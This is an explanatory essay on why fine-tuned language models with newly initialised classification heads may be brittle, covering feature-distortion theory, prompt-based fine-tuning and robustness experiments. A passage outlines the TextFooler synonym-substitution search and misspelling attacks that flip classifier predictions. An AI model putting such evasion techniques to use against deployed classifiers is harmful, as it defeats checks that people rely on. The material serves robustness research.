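# Do new output heads and mismatched training objectives make fine-tuned language models brittle?

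## How a pretrained model is given a new head, and why that might make it brittle

A pretrained language model is a neural network that has been trained on a very large body of text to predict missing words. To use it for another task, such as sorting film reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones or checking whether one sentence contradicts another, engineers usually train it further on examples that people have labelled. This is called fine-tuning. For classification, they normally also replace the model's head, the last layer or layers, which turn the internal representation of a text into an output. They do this because the original head gives a score to every word in the vocabulary, whereas the task needs a score for each class. The new head's weights start as random numbers.

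Models adapted in this way do well on ordinary test data but much worse on slightly altered data. A few synonyms or one typing error can turn a right answer into a wrong one. In *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust*, Raman, Maini and colleagues (2023) attributed much of this brittleness to two features of the method: the new head's random weights, and fine-tuning on a task that differs in form from the pretraining task. Either claim could be true without the other, and they suggest different fixes.

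### Pretraining and the standard recipe

In next-word pretraining, which the GPT models use, the network predicts each word from the words before it. In masked-word pretraining, the network predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known masked-word model. Its training program picks 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at random as targets. At each target position, the network computes a vector (a list of 768 numbers in the smaller "base" version), and the language-model head turns it into a score for each of the 30,000 tokens in the vocabulary. Training raises the score of the original token. Much of the later evidence comes from RoBERTa, a 2019 model with the same basic design that also uses masked-word pretraining.

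BERT puts a special classification token, CLS, in front of every input. The token stands for no word, and the vector at its position serves as a summary of the whole text. During pretraining, BERT received two sentences and used the CLS vector to classify whether the second followed the first in the source text, as it did half the time. RoBERTa's developers dropped this next-sentence task, so no pretraining loss acts directly on RoBERTa's CLS vector. As a result, the size of the new head differs greatly between the two models.

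The fine-tuning method in the BERT paper became standard. It removes the language-model head, attaches a new output layer that reads the CLS vector, and trains all the weights, old and new, on the labelled data. Devlin and colleagues needed only three passes over the data for most of their tasks, and they saw it as an advantage that fine-tuning leaves few weights to learn from scratch. The larger BERT was sometimes unstable on small datasets, so they repeated the fine-tuning with fresh head weights and a fresh data order, and kept the best run. Since both changed together, it is unclear from these restarts which one caused the instability.

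Developers mostly don't add new heads to large chat models today, because these models can output a label as text through their existing head. They still add them to smaller classifiers. In *Beyond Clean Accuracy*, Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026) attached classification heads to BERT and to PIXEL, a model that reads text as images, and trained head and network together. *BERT*, a 2026 documentation page for Hugging Face's widely used model library, presents an added head as the normal way to adapt the model. Through 2025 and 2026, developers have also kept attaching single-number heads to large language models to make reward models, which score a chat model's answers during its training.

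### One film review, two routes

*Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners* (Gao, Fisch and Chen, 2020) uses the example review "No reason to watch it." In head fine-tuning, the network reads the CLS token followed by the review and produces a CLS vector, which the new head turns into two numbers, one for "positive" and one for "negative". The head's weights start out random, so these numbers are meaningless at first. The training program computes the error against the correct label, "negative", and passes a correction back through the head to every layer beneath it. That correction depends on the head's weights, so the first corrections are partly arbitrary. They could cause feature distortion, a change to the pretrained representations that fits the training data but harms performance on other inputs.

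Prompt fine-tuning keeps the old head. The engineer adds a template, a short text with a blank, so that the input becomes "No reason to watch it. It was ___." The engineer also chooses candidate answers, words that stand for the classes: "great" for positive and "terrible" for negative. The language-model head scores both words for the blank, and the higher score gives the class. A pretrained model will probably favour "terrible" here before any fine-tuning. Training then strengthens the right answer across the labelled data, and it updates the whole network, just as in head fine-tuning. (Raman and colleagues call the two methods MVP, for "model-tuning via prompts", and MLP-FT.)

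Head fine-tuning and prompt fine-tuning both give class *k* the score *w*ₖ · *h*, where *h* is the vector that enters the head's last layer. In head fine-tuning, *w*ₖ starts as a row of random weights and *h* comes from the CLS token. In prompt fine-tuning, *w*ₖ starts as the row that pretraining learned for "great" or "terrible", and *h* comes from the blank. *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference* (Schick and Schütze, 2020) then puts the scores through a softmax over the classes and a cross-entropy loss, as an ordinary classifier does. So a plain comparison of the two methods changes the starting weights, the position the head reads, and the input text all at once.

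Prompt fine-tuning was originally meant to train classifiers from very few labels, not to make them robust. Schick and Schütze fine-tuned several models through templates, used them to label a larger set of unlabelled text, and trained a final classifier with a standard new head on the result. With 10 labelled restaurant reviews, their method predicted star ratings with 52.9% accuracy, against 21.1% for ordinary fine-tuning. With 1,000, the gap shrank to 64.8% against 63.0%. Their method's use of extra unlabelled text makes this comparison somewhat harder to interpret.

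Gao and colleagues worked without unlabelled text, and they did object to the new head, because 32 examples are very few for learning thousands of new weights. On film reviews, with 16 examples per class, prompt fine-tuning reached 92.7% accuracy and head fine-tuning 81.4%. When they swapped the candidate answers, so that "terrible" stood for positive and "great" for negative, the accuracy of prompt fine-tuning fell to 83.2%. The two prompt runs used the same template and training task, and differed only in which pretrained row of the head belonged to which class. So the head's starting point affects ordinary accuracy, at least with this little data, but these results don't show whether it matters under attack.

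### How many weights start out random

For a two-class task, Hugging Face's RoBERTa code builds a new head from two layers. A dense layer maps the 768 numbers of the CLS vector to another 768, using 768 × 768 weights and 768 biases, or 590,592 parameters. An output layer maps those to two scores, using 768 × 2 weights and 2 biases, or 1,538 parameters. The new head therefore has 592,130 untrained parameters, about half a percent of RoBERTa-base. Its weights start at random values and its biases usually start at zero. The language-model head that the recipe discards also begins with a 768 × 768 layer, but that layer was trained during pretraining. *What is the purpose of the additional dense layer in classification heads?*, a question on the Hugging Face forum, notes that the RoBERTa paper does not describe the extra layer in the new head, so most of the random weights are there because of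 a software convention.

BERT-base also has a dense layer of the same size between the CLS vector and the output, but that layer is already trained. According to Hugging Face, its weights come from the next-sentence task. A loading message that a user posted in *Weights not downloading* is consistent with this. It lists the word-predicting head and the output layer of the next-sentence task among the unused pretrained weights, but not the dense layer. BERT-base therefore gets 1,538 new values, and RoBERTa-base gets 385 times as many.

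Published counts of new weights depend on which head is assumed. Gao and colleagues give 2,048 for RoBERTa-large, which is right for a single output layer without biases (1,024 × 2). The library's two-layer head would add 1,051,650. Prompt fine-tuning adds no new weights in any of these models.

### Attacks and how to score them

A word-substitution attack is an automatic search for synonym replacements that change a model's prediction. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, built a widely used one, TextFooler. It needs no access to the model's insides. It only sends in texts and reads off the predicted label and the model's confidence. The search goes like this:

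1. Delete each word in turn and measure how far the confidence in the right label moves. Rank the words by this effect, and drop function words such as "the".
2. For the top word, collect up to 50 near-synonyms. Keep those with the same part of speech that also leave the sentence's meaning close to the original, by an automatic similarity score.
3. If any of these flips the label, stop, and use the one closest in meaning. If none does, keep the replacement that lowers the confidence most and go on to the next word.

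The search might change the review above to "No motive to watch it", which is clumsy but still plainly negative. On film reviews averaging 20 words, TextFooler cut the accuracy of a fine-tuned BERT from 86.0% to 11.5% while replacing about one word in six.

Misspelling attacks alter letters instead, as in "No raeson to watch it." A typo can greatly affect these models because, as Tang and colleagues note, it may break a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces. In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) reduced a BERT sentiment classifier's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8% with one well-chosen character edit per text. Both kinds of attack are deliberate, unlike distribution shift, where test data happen to differ from training data, as when a model trained on film reviews is tested on product reviews.

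Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack, which is 11.5% in the TextFooler case. Attack success rate is the share of originally correct predictions that the attack overturns, here (86.0 − 11.5) / 86.0, or about 87%. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (2021) explains that counting only originally correct predictions keeps ordinary accuracy from distorting the figure. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, instead divide by all the texts attempted. If those include reviews that the model misclassified before the attack, the success rate for the same attack is 74.5%.

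Relative drop is the fall in accuracy as a fraction of the original accuracy. On a single test set, it equals the attack success rate. The two measures can differ when the adversarial texts come from a separate, ready-made collection, because the original and adversarial accuracies are then measured on different sets of texts.

These measures can rank two models in opposite orders. In *Adversarial Robustness of Prompt-based Few-Shot Learning for Natural Language Understanding*, Nookala, Verma and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned one model with a new head on the full training data of six tasks, and another on only 64 examples per class. The first model's average accuracy fell from 91.7% on ordinary text to 59.3% on adversarial text, a relative drop of 35.3%. The second's fell from 66.2% to 50.9%, a relative drop of 23.1%. The second model is more robust by relative drop, although it gets fewer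 adversarial texts right. A classifier that gives the same answer to every input has a relative drop of zero on any balanced test, and no attack can change its answer. Nookala and colleagues chose relative drop to measure how much a good score on ordinary text overstates performance under attack. That is a reasonable aim, but someone choosing a model to deploy would mostly care about robust accuracy. The measures agree when two models have the same ordinary accuracy, and those comparisons are the easiest to interpret.

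### The two hypotheses and what they predict

The random-head hypothesis is that training a model together with a randomly initialised head makes the model brittle. On this view, gradients passed back through the random head damage the model's good representations, and starting the head with sensible weights would prevent this, even if the task were still ordinary classification.

The objective-mismatch hypothesis is that fine-tuning makes a model brittle when the new task differs in form from the pretraining task. If so, a model that learned to fill blanks should keep more of what it learned when fine-tuning also consists of filling blanks. Devlin and colleagues had already noticed a narrower mismatch in 2018, which was that the mask symbol marks the blanks in pretraining but never appears in ordinary fine-tuning. They reduced this mismatch by not using the symbol for a fifth of the target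 words.

| What changes | Random-head hypothesis | Objective-mismatch hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Only the head's starting weights, from random to trained | Brittleness falls | Brittleness stays |
| Only the objective, from picking a class to filling a blank | Brittleness stays | Brittleness falls |
| No pretraining at all | Both methods equally brittle | Both methods equally brittle |

The first row is fairly easy to test. An experimenter can freeze the pretrained network, train only a linear head on top of it (linear probing), and then fine-tune the whole model, a procedure called LP-FT. The second row is harder to test because filling a blank through the language-model head changes the objective and also starts fine-tuning with a trained head. A clean test would have to start both objectives with heads in the same condition, for example by scrambling the language-model head's weights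 before prompt fine-tuning.

The third row cannot decide between the hypotheses, because both predict that prompt fine-tuning loses its advantage without pretraining. A model that has not been pretrained has no good representations for a random head to spoil and no earlier task for fine-tuning to match. If prompt fine-tuning were still more robust in such a model, neither hypothesis would explain it, and the cause would have to be something else, perhaps the extra words in the template.

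Both hypotheses may be partly right, and then each repair alone would recover some of the lost robustness. If the random-head hypothesis is right and the harm grows with the number of random weights, the standard recipe should reduce robustness less in BERT-base, which gets 1,538 new values, than in RoBERTa-base. This would be weak evidence, since the two models also differ in how much text they were pretrained on and how they were trained. Adding or removing the dense layer within a single model would be a better test.

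## Theory: how a random head can distort pretrained features

The random-head hypothesis must explain why the new head's starting weights still matter after training has corrected them and the model fits its training data. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) gave the best-known explanation in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. They proved, for a very simple network, that a poorly initialized head can leave lasting errors in the finished model, and that these errors don't show up on data like the training data. They studied distribution shift in image classifiers, so applying their theorem to synonyms and typing errors takes further steps.

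### A two-layer linear model

The network in the proof has two layers and no nonlinearity. An input *x* is a list of *d* numbers. A matrix *B*, the feature extractor, turns *x* into *k* features, and a head *v* takes a weighted sum of them, so the output is *v* · *Bx*. *B* represents the pretrained model and starts at its pretrained value. The head starts at random values or at zero.

Kumar and colleagues assume that the correct answer has the same form, *v*★ · *B*★*x*, and that the pretrained features are good, meaning that *B* is already close to *B*★. They also assume that the training inputs cover only some of the possible directions. Their example has 10,000 input dimensions, 100 features, and training data that span 5,000 dimensions. Many weights then fit the training data exactly, and the starting point determines which of them training reaches. The shifted test data vary in every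 direction, including those absent from training. Training minimises squared error by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

In this model, fine-tuning changes the features for directions that occur in the training data and leaves the features for all other directions unchanged. Kumar and colleagues call this uneven change feature distortion. It is a problem because the same head is used for both kinds of direction. If the head starts out wrong, fine-tuning makes part of the correction in the features instead of the head, and that part doesn't apply to the unseen directions.

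### A worked example

This distortion can occur even in a model with two input numbers and a single feature. The model's output is *v*(*b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂), where *v* is the head and the pretrained values are *b*₁ = *b*₂ = 1. The correct answer is *x*₁ + *x*₂, so the pretrained feature is perfect and the right head is *v* = 1. The only training input is (1, 0), for which the correct answer is 1.

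The squared error on that input is (*vb*₁ − 1)². Gradient flow changes *v* at the rate −2(*vb*₁ − 1)*b*₁ and *b*₁ at the rate −2(*vb*₁ − 1)*v*. It never changes *b*₂, because *x*₂ is zero in the training data. The rate for *v* times *v* equals the rate for *b*₁ times *b*₁, so *v*² and *b*₁² change by equal amounts and *v*² − *b*₁² stays constant. Training stops when *vb*₁ = 1, which together with the constant *v*² − *b*₁² determines the end point. If *v* starts at 0, for example, *v*² − *b*₁² stays at −1, and substituting *b*₁ = 1/*v* gives *v*² = (√5 − 1)/2, so *v* ends near 0.79.

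| Head starts at | Head ends at | *b*₁ ends at | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.79 | 1.27 | 1 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 1.82 | 0.55 | 1 | 1.82 |
| −2 | −1.82 | −0.55 | 1 | −1.82 |

The correct output is 1 in both of the last two columns. All four models fit the training input perfectly, but only the one whose head started at 1 also gets (0, 1) right. When the head started at 0, it needed to rise to 1, but *b*₁ grew too, so the model fit the training input before the head reached 1. When the head started at 2, *b*₁ shrank and the head stayed above 1. A head that starts at −2 can't cross zero because *v*² has to stay above 3, so *b*₁ changed sign instead, and the output for (0, 1) has the wrong sign.

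Stopping early would not help, because the head that starts at 0 rises to 0.79 without ever reaching 1, and the head that starts at 2 is closest to 1 at the end of training. Linear probing does help, because with *b*₁ and *b*₂ frozen at 1, the head converges to 1 from any starting value. LP-FT then begins its second stage with no error left to correct, so the parameters don't change.

The zero head is not random, but it causes the same kind of error, and the general theorem covers it too. The term "random head" is therefore slightly misleading, because the harm comes from starting with a wrong head, usually one with random weights.

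### The theorem and its limits

Kumar and colleagues' main theorem gives a lower bound on the error of head fine-tuning under distribution shift:

√*L* ≥ √*σ* · [ (cos *θ* / √*k*) · min(*φ*, *φ*² / ‖*w*★‖) / (1 + ‖*w*★‖)² − *ε* ]

*L* is the expected squared error on the shifted data, and *w*★ is the single list of input weights that gives the correct answer. *σ* measures how much the shifted data vary in the direction where they vary least. The term cos *θ* measures the overlap between the pretrained features and the directions missing from the training data, and *ε* bounds the error in the pretrained features. The bound depends on the head's starting value, *v*₀, through *φ*² = |(*v*₀ · *v*★)² − (*v*★ · *v*★)²|. The larger *φ* is, the larger the guaranteed error. As in the example, the bound holds throughout training.

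The proof shows that the model goes wrong whether or not the head moves a long way. The features in the unseen directions haven't changed, so the model is wrong there unless the head moves close to *v*★. But a conserved quantity, the general version of *v*² − *b*₁², means that if the head moves a long way, the features in the seen directions do too, which makes the model wrong in those directions.

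In this setting, linear probing's error under distribution shift becomes negligible compared with that of head fine-tuning as the pretrained features approach perfection. On data like the training data, head fine-tuning does better when the pretrained features have some error, because it can correct them and linear probing can't.

LP-FT is supposed to combine the two advantages. The theory makes this plausible, but supports it much less strongly than the prediction that a random start does harm. Kumar and colleagues proved that LP-FT has zero error under shift when the pretrained features are perfect, but linear probing alone also has zero error in that case, so the second stage adds nothing. For imperfect features they could not derive an upper bound on LP-FT's error, and they call their result a first cut.

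They also mention another source of good starting weights. CLIP, an image model trained on captions, can classify pictures without labeled examples by comparing them with the names of the classes. An engineer could use those comparisons as the initial head and then fine-tune the whole model. Prompt fine-tuning starts similarly, with the pretrained weights for "great" and "terrible".

### The image experiments of 2022

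Kumar and colleagues tested the three methods on ten distribution shifts, using image networks pretrained in several ways. In one case they trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings. In another, the training photographs of bears showed black and sloth bears, and the test photographs showed brown and polar bears.

On test images like the training images, average accuracy was 85.1% for head fine-tuning, 82.9% for linear probing and 85.7% for LP-FT. On shifted images, it was 59.3%, 66.2% and 68.9%. LP-FT therefore beat head fine-tuning by 0.6 points on the first kind of image and 9.6 points on the second. The gain under shift varied widely between datasets. About a quarter of it came from the sketch dataset, where accuracy rose from 55.5% to 80.7%. On the shifted set closest to its training data, the gain was 1.2 points.

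Even when Kumar and colleagues used the shifted data to choose the learning rate and stopping point for fine-tuning, it reached only 61.3% accuracy on that data, against 67.1% for linear probing. When they used a worse pretrained network on the animal photographs, fine-tuning beat linear probing under shift by 71% to 66%. Both results fit the theory, which rules out early stopping as a fix and requires good pretrained features.

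Direct measurements of the features support the theory less clearly. On the animal photographs, LP-FT moved the feature vectors less than a fifteenth as far as head fine-tuning did, as predicted. The theory also predicts that head fine-tuning should change the features of training-like images more than those of shifted images, and it did, but only by about 13% (average distances of 0.0188 and 0.0167). Features in unseen directions don't move at all in the linear model, but in a real network they moved nearly as much as the others. The clean split between seen and unseen directions therefore doesn't hold in a real network, and the explanation for the accuracy gap is probably more complicated than the theorem.

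### What the head does to a transformer's features

Tomihari and Sato (2024) extended the analysis to RoBERTa-base in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) approximates training by treating the network's output as a linear function of its weights near the starting point. Its value for two inputs is the inner product of the output's gradients at those inputs. When this product is large, a training step on one input also changes the output for the other.

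Write the model as *V h*(*x*) + *b*, where *h*(*x*) is the feature vector and *V* is the head's weight matrix, with starting value *V*₀. Tomihari and Sato split the kernel for inputs *x* and *x*ᵢ into two parts:

(*h*(*x*) · *h*(*x*ᵢ) + 1) *I*  +  *V*₀ *K*(*x*, *x*ᵢ) *V*₀ᵀ

The part with the identity matrix *I* comes from changes to the head, and linear probing has only this part. The other part comes from changes to the features, and *K* is the feature extractor's own kernel. After one step of gradient descent with learning rate *η*, the feature vector of any input *x* has changed by

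*η* Σᵢ *K*(*x*, *x*ᵢ) *V*₀ᵀ *δ*ᵢ

where the sum runs over the training examples and *δ*ᵢ is the correct label minus the predicted probabilities. If a fresh head gives a negative review a 50% chance of being negative, the entries of *δ* are 0.5 and −0.5. If a probed head gives it 90%, they are 0.1 and −0.1, and the push on the features is a fifth as strong. *V*₀ᵀ sets the direction of the push. With a random head that direction is random too, which makes precise the earlier remark that the first corrections are partly arbitrary. For a linear feature extractor, *K*(*x*, *x*ᵢ) is just *x* · *x*ᵢ times the identity matrix, so inputs at right angles to all the training data keep their features, and Kumar and colleagues' central lemma follows.

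The equations also show an effect of the head's size that was left out of the earlier theory. *V*₀ appears once in the feature change but twice in the effect of that change on the output, so if the head is ten times as large, about a tenth of the feature change produces the same change in output. A probed head therefore protects the features both by being more accurate and by being larger.

Linear probing increases the head's norm (the square root of the sum of its squared weights) because of the cross-entropy loss. Once most examples are on the right side of the boundary, scaling up the scores lowers the loss further, and linear probing can do this only by enlarging the head's weights. On CB, a small dataset of sentence pairs, the norm rose from 0.951 to 24.8 during probing. An appendix table in the same paper gives 33.5 for CB. It is unclear why the two figures differ, but both are far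 above the random head's norm. On Amazon reviews, the norm reached about 120.

After head fine-tuning, by contrast, the norm on CB was 0.960, almost the same as before training. In a plot, the head's weights for each class had also barely moved, while the features had separated into clear groups. Training seems to have arranged the features around the arbitrary initial head. This is among the most direct published evidence of the random-head mechanism in a language model, although it comes from two-dimensional plots of one dataset.

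Measured feature distances are consistent with the theory. On RTE, a dataset that tests whether one sentence follows from another, features moved 21.2 units during fine-tuning with a random head and 3.3 with a head first trained by linear probing (LP-FT). The distances were 22.3 and 2.3 on the question-answering dataset BoolQ, and 21.1 and 11.5 on CB. Learning rates could explain some of the difference on CB, where the rate for LP-FT was a tenth of the rate for fine-tuning with a random head. But the rates were equal on RTE and BoolQ, where the differences were larger.

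Tomihari and Sato also separated the head's size from its accuracy by multiplying its weights by factors from 0.1 to 100 before fine-tuning. Larger heads almost always led to smaller feature changes, whether the heads were random or probed. Among large heads, probed ones generally still changed the features less than random ones, except on CB. Scaling a head and its bias doesn't change which class gets the highest score, so the effect comes entirely from training. Larger heads also make the model overconfident, which they corrected afterwards by dividing the scores by a constant. A large head doesn't guarantee a good result. In the worked example, the head that started at 2 ended up further from the truth than the one that started at 0.

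The derivation covers a single step of gradient descent in the linear approximation, while the models trained for ten passes over the data with a different optimiser. A more serious concern is that the theorem assumes nearly perfect features. Linear probing reached 57.7% on RTE, where guessing gives about 50%, and head fine-tuning reached 74.7%. On BoolQ the figures were 64.7% and 78.7%. Before fine-tuning, the feature vectors of different texts also pointed in almost the same direction, with an average cosine similarity above 0.99. This is not very surprising, because RoBERTa's pretraining put no loss on its CLS vector. But these results mean that on some language tasks a new head reads features that are far from those the theorem assumes, and fine-tuning has to change them a lot.

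### When features change too little

Protecting the pretrained features can do harm if they need to change for the new task. Ren, Bae and colleagues (2023) studied this in *How to prepare your task head for finetuning* by stopping linear probing early. They describe each feature update as the product of a slowly changing kernel, a direction determined by the head, and an "energy", the gap between the correct label and the predicted probabilities (*δ* in Tomihari and Sato's equation). They show that the average feature change is at most a constant times the average energy at the start of fine-tuning. They describe this bound as loose, but it illustrates the trade-off. A random head produces high energy and an erratic direction, while a head that already fits every training example leaves almost no energy, so the features barely change.

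In their experiments, the best amount of probing was usually somewhere between none and full probing. They pretrained one image network on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, and then trained it to recognise species of flower. Accuracy was 60.7% from a random head, 44.0% after full probing (200 rounds), and 63.7% after the best number of rounds. Full probing thus lowered accuracy by almost 17 points when the pretrained features suited the task badly. With a network pretrained on a much larger and more varied set of photographs, the figures were 77.0%, 84.9% and 86.8%. The best setting gave the highest accuracy in all ten of their comparisons. This was partly to be expected, because they chose it on validation data from a range that included no probing and full probing, so it could hardly do much worse than either.

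Ren and colleagues also tested whether the features end up different. They fine-tuned seven copies of a small digit-recognition network after different amounts of probing, then swapped heads and bodies to make 49 combinations. Bodies trained with little or no probing worked badly with the other copies' heads, while those trained after longer probing were largely interchangeable. Starting with an unprepared head does seem to change the features more. This isn't always worse for accuracy, and they recommend it when the pretrained features are too specific to their original data.

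Their analysis implies that a larger random head takes longer to settle, which prolongs the phase in which the features move in inconsistent directions. This supports the guess that the two-layer head in Hugging Face's RoBERTa code does more damage than BERT's smaller new head, although Ren and colleagues tested no language models.

### The relative size of the layers

Recent theory suggests that the effect of a new head depends on how large its initial weights are compared with those of the layers beneath. *Optimal Representation Size* (2026) points out that engineers often give new heads small initial weights, and that training can then change mostly the head and leave the pretrained layers relatively intact. If fine-tuning works this way in practice, that would be evidence against the random-head hypothesis.

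The worked example shows this effect when the features are larger. If the pretrained values are *b*₁ = *b*₂ = 2, the right head is 0.5. With the head starting at 0, the model's answer for (0, 1) after fine-tuning is 0.97 instead of 0.79. With *b*₁ = *b*₂ = 10, it is 0.99995. The head still starts out completely wrong, but it needs to change so little that the features barely move. This is consistent with Kumar and colleagues' theorem, whose lower bound also becomes tiny when the correct weights are small relative to the features.

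In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita (2026) analyzed the role of scale in diagonal linear networks, another simplified model. Depending on its initial weights, the network falls into one of four regimes, which differ in how much fine-tuning reuses the pretrained features and how much it refines them. Relatively small weights in the earlier layers allow both reuse and refinement, which gives the lowest error when the new task needs only some of the pretrained features. The best scale therefore depends on the task, much like the best amount of probing in Ren and colleagues' work.

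In Tomihari and Sato's measurements, RoBERTa's new head was small, yet the features moved a long way and the head's norm hardly changed. This is the opposite of what *Optimal Representation Size* describes, and it suggests that RoBERTa is not in the harmless regime. The optimiser is a likely reason. Under plain gradient descent, a small head produces small gradients in the layers beneath it, so those layers change little. But most engineers fine-tune language models with Adam, which rescales each weight's update by the size of its recent gradients. Small gradients then produce updates of normal size, so a small head protects the pretrained layers much less.

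Other results from 2026 limit what we can conclude from the original theorem. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves a guarantee for training a sufficiently wide pretrained network together with a random linear head, so a random head doesn't rule out learning the new task well. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) agrees that ordinary fine-tuning can distort features, but shows that linear probing also has a weakness. In its model, the task needs some features that pretraining didn't supply. The probe compensates by giving the pretrained features the wrong weights, even with unlimited data, so LP-FT starts from a head that is better than random but still inaccurate.

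### What theory says about prompts

There is much less theory for the objective-mismatch hypothesis. In *Why Do Pretrained Language Models Help in Downstream Tasks?*, Wei, Xie and Ma (2021) compare heads with prompts, but only with the pretrained model frozen. They assume that the text is generated by a hidden Markov model, in which a hidden state changes from word to word and each state has its own probabilities of producing each word. They also assume that the pretrained model predicts missing words perfectly and that the label depends on the hidden state at the start.

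They proved that a linear head on the word predictions can recover the label if the states' word probabilities are linearly independent, meaning that no state's probabilities are a weighted combination of the others'. That requires at least as many words as hidden states, which they consider unrealistic for language. Training a soft prompt as well, which is a vector placed in front of the text, means the condition has to hold only for the states that matter to the task. The prompt works like an extra word that rules out the irrelevant states. In simulations with a vocabulary of ten symbols and between 4 and 30 hidden states, adding a soft prompt improved accuracy throughout, and the gain was largest when the states outnumbered the symbols.

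Wei and colleagues extended both results to a model with a lasting memory that represents things like a text's topic or sentiment. In this model, an attention head, which can pick out the most informative positions, recovers the label under weaker conditions, and adding a soft prompt weakens them further. These theorems give some reason to think that prompts make pretrained knowledge easier to reach. They have little to do with brittleness, because the pretrained model is frozen and its features can't be distorted, and even the prompted version uses a new linear head. The theorems also show only that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them. Wei and colleagues call analyzing full fine-tuning a major open question.

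Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) analysed training of the whole model in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They studied when fine-tuning shows "kernel behaviour", in which the output changes almost linearly with the weights and the gradients barely change from the start. A model that behaves like this has adapted only mildly. Their theorem applies to tasks they call natural, which an infinitely wide pretrained model would already answer correctly when prompted. For these tasks, and under some technical conditions on the network, prompt fine-tuning shows kernel behaviour in the limit of infinite width. They add that a task with a randomly initialised head can never be natural, because its initial error stays large however wide the network is.

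This comes closest to a theorem in favour of prompt fine-tuning. It gives a condition under which fine-tuning with a prompt barely changes the features. The guarantee doesn't apply to random heads, but that doesn't prove that they distort the features. Malladi and colleagues motivate the condition by saying that a good prompt turns the task into a special case of pretraining, but the condition depends only on the error at the start of fine-tuning, which is the same quantity as Ren and colleagues' energy. Any other way of starting with the right answers, such as a very accurate probed head, would also lower that error, so the theorem doesn't separate the effect of the objective from that of the head.

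Their experiments come a little closer to doing so. They compared fine-tuning RoBERTa-base with a kernel method that keeps the pretrained gradients fixed, on 14 tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. With prompts, the kernel method roughly matched fine-tuning on 12 tasks, and 8 of these met all the criteria for kernel behaviour, whose thresholds Malladi and colleagues set by hand. The kernel method did badly where the prompt was poor. On the task of sorting questions by type, where the template was just a colon, it reached 56.0% with 16 examples per class, against 80.3% for fine-tuning.

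They then repeated part of the experiment without prompts, using a classification head on the CLS vector. The kernel method fell short of fine-tuning by up to 16 points, on tasks where the gap with a prompt was only 3. They had trained the head by linear probing first, so random weights can't explain the difference. This modestly supports the objective-mismatch hypothesis, but the difference could also come from the extra words in the template or from reading the blank instead of the CLS vector. The experiment measured how well a kernel imitates fine-tuning and did not test how well a model withstands attack.

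### From shifted data to deliberate attacks

All of these theorems concern accuracy or feature change, and none includes an attacker who alters a particular text. The closest result is in a footnote, where Kumar and colleagues note that their average error over shifted data equals the worst error at any single point within a certain distance of zero. The two are equal because both the model and the correct answer are linear.

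In a linear model, the argument also covers an attacker who starts from a real input instead of from zero. Let Δ be the difference between the learned weights and the correct ones. The error is zero on a training input that the model fits exactly, but an attacker who moves that input by a distance *r* can raise the error to *r*‖Δ‖. When the shifted data vary equally in all directions, with unit variation in each, ‖Δ‖ equals √*L*, so the lower bound on error under shift also gives a lower bound on error under attack.

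In the worked example, the attacker can change the training input from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The correct answer remains 1, just as replacing a word with a synonym is meant to keep a review's label the same. The output of the model whose head started at 1 doesn't change, but the other models' outputs change to 0.79 and 1.82 because their features are distorted.

The result depends on that kind of change, though. Robustness can also be measured by how far the output can move under any change of a given size, whether or not the correct answer moves too. Per unit of change, the output can move by at most 1.41 for the correct model, 1.27 for the one that started at 0, and 2.07 for the one that started at 2. By this measure, the model that started at 0 is the most robust of the three, even though its features are distorted. Feature distortion makes a model wrong in some directions, but it does not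 necessarily make the model more sensitive overall.

In text classification, a word substitution matters only if it moves the input across the boundary between classes, and none of the theorems bounds the distance to that boundary. It is also unclear whether synonyms count as unseen directions. The theorem predicts damage where training data are missing, but a fine-tuning set of tens of thousands of reviews contains most common words, if not in every combination.

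The largest gap concerns the pretrained features, which Kumar and colleagues assume are right for the shifted data, so that keeping them is bound to help. For word substitutions, the equivalent assumption is that a pretrained model already represents "No reason to watch it" and "No motive to watch it" almost identically in the features that matter for the label. Pretraining to predict missing words gives some support for this, since synonyms occur in similar contexts, but it also rewards the model for distinguishing words that fit a sentence slightly differently. If the pretrained features are easy to disturb, a method that preserves them will also preserve that weakness.

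## The main experiment: the same model tuned with a new head and with a prompt

Theory alone can't settle whether real language models resist attack better when fine-tuning starts from the pretrained head, so Raman and colleagues tested this. They fine-tuned the same pretrained models with a new head and with prompts, then attacked both versions. With a full training set, prompt fine-tuning hardly improves ordinary accuracy, but it had higher accuracy under attack in all 36 comparisons the paper reports, each for one model, dataset and attack.

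### How the comparison worked

The tasks came from five datasets. In SST-2 the model classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. In AG News it sorts news items into four topics, and in DBPedia14 it sorts short descriptions into 14 categories, such as companies, athletes and plants. In BoolQ it reads a passage and answers a yes-or-no question about it, and in MRPC it decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. RoBERTa-base, the main model, was tested on all five datasets, BERT-base on three, and GPT-2, which predicts the next word, on two.

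For head fine-tuning, RoBERTa got the usual two-layer head and BERT a single output layer. For prompt fine-tuning, Raman and colleagues wrote four templates per dataset and used the class names as candidate answers. On BoolQ the templates were "Answer to the question is ___", "I think ___", "The answer is ___" and a bare blank. The language-model head scores "true" and "false" in each of the four versions of the input, and the word with the higher average score is the prediction. The prompt-tuned model is therefore also a small ensemble, combining four passes over each text, whereas the model with a new head makes only one. The extra passes made prediction take about one and a half times as long.

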